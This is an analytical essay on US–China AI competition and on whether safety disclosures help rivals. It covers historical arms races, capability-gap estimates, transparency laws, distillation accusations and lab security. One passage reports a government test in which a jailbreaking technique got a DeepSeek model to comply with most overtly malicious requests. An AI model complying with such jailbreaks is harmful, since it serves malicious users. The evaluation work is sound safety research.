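The Soviet Union raced to develop biological weapons against an American offensive programme that no longer existed. President Nixon ended that programme in 1969, and both countries then joined a treaty that banned such weapons but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own work, much of it in closed cities that did not appear on most maps. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said they favoured performance over safety because the United States might catch up. In April 1979, anthrax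 escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. (Emery-Xu and colleagues date the leak to 1982 and put the deaths above 100.)

In this case, the United States had told the truth about stopping, but its rival had no way to check. The case therefore concerns information about compliance more than capability. It is weaker evidence about motives, because officials who wanted the weapons for other reasons would also have found an American threat useful.

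### Sputnik and the South African bomb

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but had underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given little priority to speed in the American programme. The launch was a public and genuine demonstration of Soviet progress, and it started a race by correcting the American mistake. Eisenhower revived Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project, but its first launch attempt exploded on the pad in December. An Army team launched the first American satellite at the end of January 1958.

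*Counter considerations on AI arms races* cites the space race and the atomic bomb as the two clearest examples of one country's advance provoking another's. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union no longer had to estimate whether a bomb would work. It turned its small wartime project into a crash programme and tested a bomb in 1949.

South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and avoided a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues date its programme from 1971 to its dismantling in 1990 and 1991. South Africa assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990. All were simple fission devices, although Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear. The United States was suspicious enough to embargo nuclear fuel when South Africa refused inspections, but outsiders did not realise how far the work had gone. In 1977, however, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a test site in the Kalahari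 desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the test.

South Africa had no close nuclear competitor, so it is unclear who would have raced if it had announced its bombs. The superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads between them, and none of South Africa's neighbours had a nuclear weapons programme. Secrecy probably spared the country sanctions or an attack.

### Do the cases fit the theory?

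Emery-Xu and colleagues show formally that openness makes a race less intense when the gap between rivals is wide and more intense when it is narrow. They illustrate this with a table of four cases, in which each cell gives the risk the laggard takes.

| What states know | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Own capability only | Low: South African bomb | High: missile race |
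| Both capabilities | High: space race | Low: Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The space race fits this pattern best. The United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Sputnik's public success made the Americans hurry. However, the main evidence that they took more risk is the explosion of an uncrewed Vanguard rocket in December 1957.

South Africa is misclassified if the leaders are the superpowers, which were decades ahead of it. The missile race has a different problem, because the United States, the supposed laggard, was really the leader. In the model, a state with private information knows its own strength and makes a fair guess about its rival's. The United States guessed wrong, partly because the Soviet Union was lying. Much of what followed was also an ordinary race to build more missiles.

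The space and missile cases are hard to separate. A version of the Soviet intercontinental missile launched Sputnik in the same month that, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev falsely boasted about missile numbers. The successful launch made his boast easier to believe. A government can therefore reveal one capability openly and leave its rival more mistaken about another.

In the treaty cell, most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. But members also gain access to civilian nuclear technology and risk retaliation if they cheat, so the wide gap is only one possible reason for their restraint. Argentina and Brazil, two of the paper's examples, spent years outside the treaty and were suspicious of each other's nuclear work. They had similar capabilities, and they eased the rivalry by opening their facilities to joint inspections in 1991.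 The danger fell as these near equals became more open, although both countries had also recently left military rule.

The Manhattan Project is not in the table. The United States was far ahead of Germany but feared that the two were close, so the project's place would depend on whether the real gap or the feared gap is used. It belongs with the missile race if the real gap is used, and the table predicts high risk. It belongs with South Africa if the feared gap is used, and the table's prediction of low risk is wrong.

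The cases suggest that alarming news about a rival speeds up a race much more than reassuring news slows it, a difference the table does not show. Alarming news had this effect whether it was true, as with Sputnik and Hiroshima, or false, as with the missile gap. But the Manhattan Project continued after the Strasbourg papers, the American missile force grew after 1961, and Soviet biologists kept working after Nixon's announcement, which they did not believe. By then the programmes had budgets, staff and other purposes. These are a handful of famous races, and a race that reassurance prevented would leave fewer traces, but they suggest that accurate information helps most before a government has committed itself.

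### How far behind is China?

Analysts can measure AI capability more openly than anyone could count Soviet missiles, because American and Chinese companies sell or publish their models. Analysts usually take a Chinese model's test score and find when an American model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 using a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 from the American company Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newest public model scored 368.

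The figure depends on the calculation date. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that customers could already use the model on 23 October, when the gap was 52 days. He also cites a different index, from Artificial Analysis, on which the model scored 55 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

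The choice of test makes a larger difference. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The model was level with American models about two months old on DeepSeek's published results, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests.

CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success rises with θ − δ along an S-shaped curve. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the ability scale, the best American model scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means the American model has more than ten times the odds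 of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on familiar public tests, scoring 97 per cent on a mathematics competition where GPT-5.5 scored 100. The gap was wider on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, where DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer may have trained its model on public test questions, deliberately or not, and can choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, although it belongs to a government with a stake in the comparison. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

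The gap also varies by skill. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI estimated the best open-weight model to be six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, which placed it between American models released in March and April. The leaders scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it may differ from Raschka's partly because it used a different model.

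Even within cybersecurity, the size of the gap depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of about four months on short exercises and seven months on a simulated attack on a company network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). Models a few months apart can also differ greatly in what they can do. In a joint British and American test described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, leading American models developed attacks that took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure at release, did so in none.

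| Estimate (2026) | Model and skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 2 months |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Leading open models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | About 3 months |

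All these estimates compare available models, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The real gap between the laboratories equals the measured gap plus the time American firms hold a model back, minus the time Chinese firms do. If the measured gap is 64 days, and American firms wait 120 days before release and Chinese firms wait 30, the real gap is 154 days. If the waiting times are reversed, China is 26 days ahead. Neither government can rule out such a difference between the measured and real gaps from public scores alone.

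### DeepSeek and the argument for speed

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value in a day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, many commentators argued that China had shown it could match the best American models, so the United States had to race harder or face domination by whoever won. LawAI considers this argument misguided.

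R1 was 130 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, so talk of parity was exaggerated. But the release did correct an underestimate of the rival. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes R1's success to a Chinese laboratory that turned to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. As with Sputnik, people cited a public demonstration by a rival many had discounted as a reason to move faster. It is harder to show that anyone did so as a result. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their plan to spend 500 billion dollars on data centres, the day after R1 came out and before the market reacted, so that plan must have had other causes.

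The argument came up again in July 2026 with the AI model Kimi K3. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the White House adviser David Sacks took the model as evidence that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

### Would seeing more slow the race?

By testing released models, each government can learn roughly what its rival can do, but little about how carefully the rival works. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) thinks that not knowing how carefully the rival works makes the race more dangerous. Without information about the other side's testing and guardrails, he argues, leaders in both countries will "understandably assume the worst" and conclude that their rival is neglecting safety to get ahead.

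*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the previous year. An American official cannot tell whether the other five ran no tests or ran tests without publishing the results, and one who plans for the worst case will assume they ran none.

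Sheehan thinks detailed conversation, for instance in official talks, can show whether people on the other side understand a danger and have worked on it, without either side having to take the other's word. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", their answers to technical questions will often show whether that is true. Such evidence is not proof, since officials who understand a danger may still ignore it, but it can correct a belief that the rival has given the danger no thought.

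One reply is that both countries would race even if they judged each other accurately. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes both governments as wanting a decisive advantage, and a president who repeatedly says that whichever nation leads in AI "wins". A leader who wants to come first has a reason to hurry however careful the rival is, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Thorbecke favours more visibility, but observes that American companies often cite China when they face more pressure from one another. Sheehan himself expects each country to act on safety out of self-interest, whatever the other does.

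The reply is persuasive about the race as a whole, and the American missile build-up after 1961 supports it, but it does not show that visibility is useless. Sheehan's claim is about how much safety each side gives up out of fear of the other. A country can want to win and still prefer to run its safety tests before going ahead if it believes its rival is doing the same. None of the historical cases tests this directly, because the mistakes were about how far along a rival was or whether it had stopped, not about how carefully it worked.

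Better information about Chinese safety practice would probably change little in the race among American companies, which can study one another's models as soon as they are released. It could matter more in Washington, where Trump has resisted stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. Evidence that Chinese developers were working under similar limits would weaken that objection, while contrary evidence would strengthen it.

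## What a rival learns from disclosure

To reassure a rival about safety, a developer or its government has to let the rival see something, and what the rival sees may help it catch up. This is the main objection to one-sided transparency, in which one competitor discloses information and the other does not. The argument has five premises:

1. The disclosures contain information that is useful for developing AI.
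2. The rival is able to use it.
3. The rival could not easily get it another way.
4. The rival gives nothing comparable back.
5. The loss outweighs the benefits of disclosure.

All five have to hold for the same piece of information. For instance, a model's weights would help a rival, but the American transparency laws do not require companies to publish them.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes much of this argument in reply to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that laboratories should have to disclose their safety evaluations. Arnold, a political scientist who has written against excessive government secrecy, would accept disclosure rules for moderately risky models, but would still have the state enforce secrecy about their weights, new algorithms and architectures. For the most dangerous models, he wants a classification system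 that "treats models and the methods to build them as state secrets", because he fears that China could otherwise reach AGI first.

The complaint that China takes without giving back is more common in discussions of theft. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional advisory commission on China that if Americans are to give up energy, water and legal protections for AI, "the benefits should not accrue to China".

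Supporters of transparency agree that companies should be able to keep some information secret. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman sponsoring a federal disclosure bill, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that companies should not have to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math". He and Arnold disagree about how much else should be public.

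### What each kind of document reveals

A safety framework explains how a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, and what it will do if it is. A system card, published with a new model, gives test results, known weaknesses and an outline of the safeguards. Neither is meant to teach anyone how to train a model, whereas research papers are meant to pass on methods. In its paper on the GRPO technique, for example, DeepSeek described a way to train a model by trial and error with less computing power, and American laboratories could read it as easily as Chinese ones.

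| Publication | What a rival developer gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A list of feared dangers and the rules for responding | Nearly everything needed to build a model |
| System card | Strengths, weaknesses and an outline of safeguards | Architecture, data and training recipe |
| Research paper | A method to copy, if the paper is detailed enough | The trained model and usually the data |
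| Open weights | A finished model to run, adapt and train further | The original data and training process |

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to share information that hardly overlaps with the secrets worth stealing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divides those secrets into model weights, algorithms, training data and chip designs. She wants companies to share test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, figures on how far AI is automating their own research, and whistleblowers' reports.

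Toner is right about know-how, but test results and figures on automated research are also information about capabilities. A rival could tell from the research figures whether a company's lead is about to grow, and might spend more on automated research as a result. She would deal with this by limiting who sees the information. Results on cyberattacks or biological weapons could go only to the government, and an auditor could examine other sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement.

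Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence that safety documents reveal little to rivals. It accuses Chinese firms of copying its models, yet its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls for a law requiring every large developer to publish a framework and system cards. This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic already published both and a law would make its competitors do the same. The proposal would also let companies redact sensitive details.

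Information about training is closer to what a rival needs. A separate Californian law has required developers since January 2026 to post documentation about their training data, and Beyer's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set national rules on disclosing how the largest models are trained and tested. Whether such rules would help a rival depends on how much detail they require. A rival would gain little from learning that a company used scraped web pages and licensed books, but a description of how the company filtered them could save months of experiments.

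### What the law makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to publish a safety framework if they train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, use outside testers, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law does not require them to disclose architecture or training methods.

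New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the starting dates for the New York law and a similar one in Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Those that sign the code's safety chapter send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act also requires a public summary of the training data.

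| Rules | Start | What the public sees | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework, and risk summaries for each new model | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Framework, and transparency reports | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California, with independent audits added |
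| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Summaries, where needed | Full frameworks and model reports |

California's rules on companies' internal use of their models matter most for the race, because a rival would very much like to know what a company's unreleased models can do. An early version of SB 53 would have made the risk assessments for these models public. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators changed this so that companies send only summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months and in confidence. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests.

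Companies may also redact what they publish. Under SB 53 they can remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Signatories of the European code may leave commercially sensitive details out of their summaries.

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Lawfare, 2025), Hattingh argues that trade secret exemptions could make the disclosures meaningless. He was writing about the bills then before legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. A trade secret is any information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret, so the category extends far beyond algorithms. If a company invented a very efficient safety test that a competitor could reproduce after hearing the basic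 idea, it could lawfully redact the whole test, and the public could not judge whether the test worked. Even the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability might qualify as a trade secret. Hattingh also expects companies to redact doubtful cases, since the bills included no procedure for contesting redactions.

He proposes barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the state challenge their redactions. He wants this done early because if AI companies come to expect generous protection, later laws that reduce it may be open to challenge as a taking of their property. In 1984 the Supreme Court treated the publication of Monsanto's pesticide data as a taking where the company had submitted the data under a promise of secrecy, but not where it had submitted data without that promise.

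Hattingh's objection conflicts with the argument against transparency. If companies can remove whatever a rival could use, the published documents contain little useful development data. They may then also do little for the public, leaving less benefit to weigh against any loss. Redactions can also help rivals, because a company that has to describe the character of what it removed shows them roughly where to look, much as Flerov inferred from missing physics papers that the Americans were working on a bomb.

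### Showing that something is possible

A follower can learn a great deal just from knowing that a leader has succeeded. Suppose a research project would cost 20 and be worth 100 if it worked, and a laboratory thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that anyone can make it work. The expected return is 15, so the laboratory does not try. After a rival succeeds, the laboratory may still think it has only a 50 per cent chance of finding out how, but the expected return is now 50, which makes the project worth trying.

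Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because many athletes ran a mile in under four minutes once Roger Bannister had shown it was possible. Reasoning models are the clearest recent case in AI. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. It reported that it had trained the model to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for success) and that the model did better with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Several other laboratories still had reasoning models within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, although its figure for o1 is a guess. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

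In an earlier example from biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-structure competition in late 2020, and outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The academics worked without the details of AlphaFold 2's design, because DeepMind published its paper on the same day as theirs.

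These cases support the claim that disclosure helps followers, but they are poor evidence against safety reports. OpenAI and DeepMind revealed what was possible by showing their results, which companies do anyway to attract customers or scientific credit. A transparency rule would help rivals further mainly if it made companies reveal what their unreleased models can do. If the rule exposed a breakthrough that a company would otherwise have kept private for four more months, rivals could start looking for the method four months sooner. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by keeping assessments of internal use confidential.

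### What else a follower needs

Chips are the main limit on what Chinese laboratories can do with new information. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A laboratory that knew every method behind a new American model on the day of its release would still need to run experiments to find out which methods work at the scale its chips allow, and then take perhaps three months to train its own model. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that learning from others does not spare them most of the experiments.

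Information is still useful to a rival that is short of chips. If a leader has ten times as much computing power as a follower, and secret methods that get three times as much out of each chip, its overall advantage is thirtyfold. If the methods leak, the leader keeps only its tenfold advantage in hardware. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours the poorer side very much, since ideas also flow to the richer one.

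The limit on chips is also not absolute. Lohn reports that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. Companies can also rent chips abroad. The US commerce secretary told senators in April 2026 that China had bought none of the advanced chips Washington had agreed to sell it, apparently because Beijing prefers to build up its own industry. Days before Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were too short of computing power to reach the frontier. SemiAnalysis's founder then credited a small, very talented team with making up for much of the shortage, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

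Skilled staff matter because written instructions leave a lot out. Someone who stole the designs for a machine that prints advanced chips would still struggle to build it, and keeping it running takes engineers with decades of experience. Lohn adds that this protection may weaken as companies write down more of what their employees know so that AI agents can use it. China has many engineers who can turn a hint into a working system, as its quick response to o1 showed. The premise that a rival can use what it learns is therefore sound for methods and algorithms. It is weaker for chip designs, which are of limited use without a leading factory, because the Taiwanese company TSMC owns nearly all of those factories.

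### Copying a model through its answers

A follower may not need disclosures if it can learn the same things elsewhere. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, requires only access to the stronger model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In the original 2015 method, the smaller model learned from the probabilities that the larger one assigned to all possible answers. An outside company usually sees only the answers, so it collects many of them as training data.

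Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation, in breach of its terms of service. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), based on 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of the ability of its R1 model on to smaller models.

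How much distillation helps is harder to establish. On one mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 per cent. Models distilled from it scored 73 per cent with 32 billion parameters but only 29 per cent with 1.5 billion. Across a wider range of skills, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make computing power go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers that disguised the companies' location, shared premium subscriptions among teams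 of developers, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. According to ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, they also warned that distillation lets Chinese firms keep closing the gap without spending as much on research.

China rejected the accusation the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson calls distillation a neutral and common technique, says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) adds the ministry's complaint that security agencies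 were intervening in ordinary business. In AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributes China's progress to self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry's statement calls the charge groundless but also defends the practice, so it does not clearly deny that the companies did it. Moonshot has denied it, according to Liu's *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (2026).

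The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy. The campaigns are good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but they do not show how much the data improved their models. Toner, testifying in April, agreed that the evidence of distillation was strong but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers distillation useful for getting a model started on reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

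Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, describes distillation in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* as a way to begin the later stages of training. A developer collects perhaps a million good questions, has a stronger model answer them, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Writing the questions is often the hardest part, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. A long process of filtering, correction and reinforcement learning follows. As companies devote more of their effort to reinforcement learning, imitation contributes less of the final performance.

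The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. Both could be partly right if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it. The agencies are also careless about dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later that year, and R1 first appeared in January. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 under the same names, which may explain how it could have used the newer models to train them, but not the mid-2025 date.

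The quality of Kimi K3 also makes it less plausible that the model was purely copied. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, argues that the narrow gap between it and the best American models reflects a great deal of Chinese talent and money. A company that copies a rival's model should find it easy to approach that model's quality and hard to surpass it. On the day of the accusation, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Epoch AI agrees that distillation mainly helps a company catch up, but points out that a company that has caught up is better placed to overtake with an idea of its own.

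Only the companies could test distillation's effect directly, by training the same model with and without the American outputs. On the published evidence, distillation gives Chinese developers a real boost and saves them money, but probably does not account for most of their progress. Either way, distillation depends on access to products, not on safety reports. Some disclosure could still help a rival, because a model's answers show what it can do and how it reasons but not how its developer trained it. A distiller could therefore learn something new from a paper describing the training.

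The agencies' advisory is an example of deliberate one-sided disclosure. To help American companies catch distillers, it names warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Distillers can read the advisory too, but the agencies evidently decided that warning the companies was worth that risk.

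### Theft and the movement of staff

Toner cites three thefts to show that distillation is only one of several ways information leaks from AI companies. Theft can also reveal things that a model's answers do not contain. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company develops its technology. OpenAI reportedly believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, which makes the intruder's success more worrying. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

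The few known thefts cannot show how much rivals have stolen, because the most successful ones may never be discovered. Researchers who have studied laboratory security are pessimistic. Arnold thinks Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including model weights and architectures. He relies on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". The report also covers an attack that reconstructed a small model's architecture from the power consumption of its hardware.

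If Arnold is right about that, he has weakened the case against disclosure, because a rival that already has the weights learns little from a safety report. He could reply that the United States should secure its laboratories first, which would make secrecy more valuable. But the value of withholding a document would then depend on security that he says will take years to build.

Secrecy can give rivals more reason to spy. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, it did not release the model to the public. Lohn observes that China therefore had to steal the model to find out what it could do. Published test results would have given China some of that information, but not the model itself or the software vulnerabilities it had found.

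People also carry knowledge across borders, usually legally. An algorithmic secret may be only a sentence or two long, so a researcher can remember it and take it to a new employer. China has recruited scientists from abroad through schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program, and Lohn says it has also used coercion. But much of the movement comes from people studying abroad and pursuing their own ambitions. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Liu recounts that he turned down a job at Apple because he wanted to start a company.

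Stricter rules on foreign researchers could slow this movement but also harm the United States. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI, partly because the pay is much better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Toner recommends carefully vetting the people who handle the most sensitive secrets, and warns that broad restrictions would drive away staff American companies depend on.

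### Who is kept in the dark?

Some supporters of transparency reply that secrecy hides more from the public at home than from foreign intelligence services. They most often cite the Manhattan Project. Most members of Congress knew nothing about it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Meanwhile, Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were sending the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. Toner similarly argues that spies can already try to reach the sensitive information on an AI company's systems, while Congress and the executive branch can see little of what the company is doing.

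If a document would be worth 100 to a rival that has a 60 per cent chance of getting the same information anyway, publishing it gives the rival an expected gain of 40. If the home public has only a 5 per cent chance of finding out by itself, its expected gain is 95 per cent of the document's value to it. Better laboratory security would weaken this argument for publishing, because a rival with only a 10 per cent chance of stealing the information would gain an expected 90 from publication.

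Foreign intelligence services do not discover everything. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme from the West for well over a decade, until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Theft also takes time and may give one government a partial or unreliable copy, whereas publication gives every company in every country the full text at once. So a detailed training method may be worth withholding even if China has a fair chance of stealing it.

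Chinese laboratories can run most tests on released models themselves, so publishing the results gives them little they could not get otherwise. It is more plausible that a rival could not otherwise get test results for unreleased models, which are the information that home governments most lack and that would help a rival most if published. Sending these results to officials in confidence, as California does, keeps them off the internet but creates another copy to steal. However, California's SB 53 limits access to officials who need to know, and a thief would learn much less from a quarterly summary of risks than from the company's own servers.

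## Whether disclosure is returned

Critics of one-sided transparency also say that China discloses nothing comparable in return and that the loss outweighs any benefit. Whether the first claim is true depends on the kind of information. Chinese developers publish more know-how than the leading American companies but less about safety, and both governments keep their military work secret. The second claim can be wrong because some disclosures benefit the country that makes them even if its rival discloses nothing.

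### What each country publishes

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day, according to The Wire China (2026), it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Chinese laboratories also describe many of their methods in detail, as DeepSeek did with GRPO. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not let anyone download their best models. American companies therefore get weights and methods from China without offering the same in return. They probably gain less from them than a follower would, because a leader already knows much of what it reads.

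A company can publish a model's weights and still say little about how it made the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led ranking, scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose, such as their data sources and the energy they used in training. In the December 2025 edition, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26. Among American companies, Anthropic scored 46, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14, so scores differed more among the American companies than between the two countries.

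Open weights also let American officials produce safety information that a Chinese developer has not published. In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get round safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Chinese testers can send questions to American models, often through resellers, but they cannot run those models on their own machines or examine the weights.

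Outside tests cannot show what a developer knew before release, what it would do after a dangerous result, or what its unreleased models can do. Chinese companies disclose much less about this than American companies do. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety test results over a year. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to test their models for dangers and be more open about safety, but American companies have published far more about how they would keep such promises.

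The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. The three Chinese companies it covered got a D or D−, as did xAI and Meta. These grades partly reward voluntary disclosure, which is less common in China, where companies answer to a regulator. Some of the non-disclosure may come from habit more than secrecy. DeepSeek added a detailed safety evaluation to the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025.

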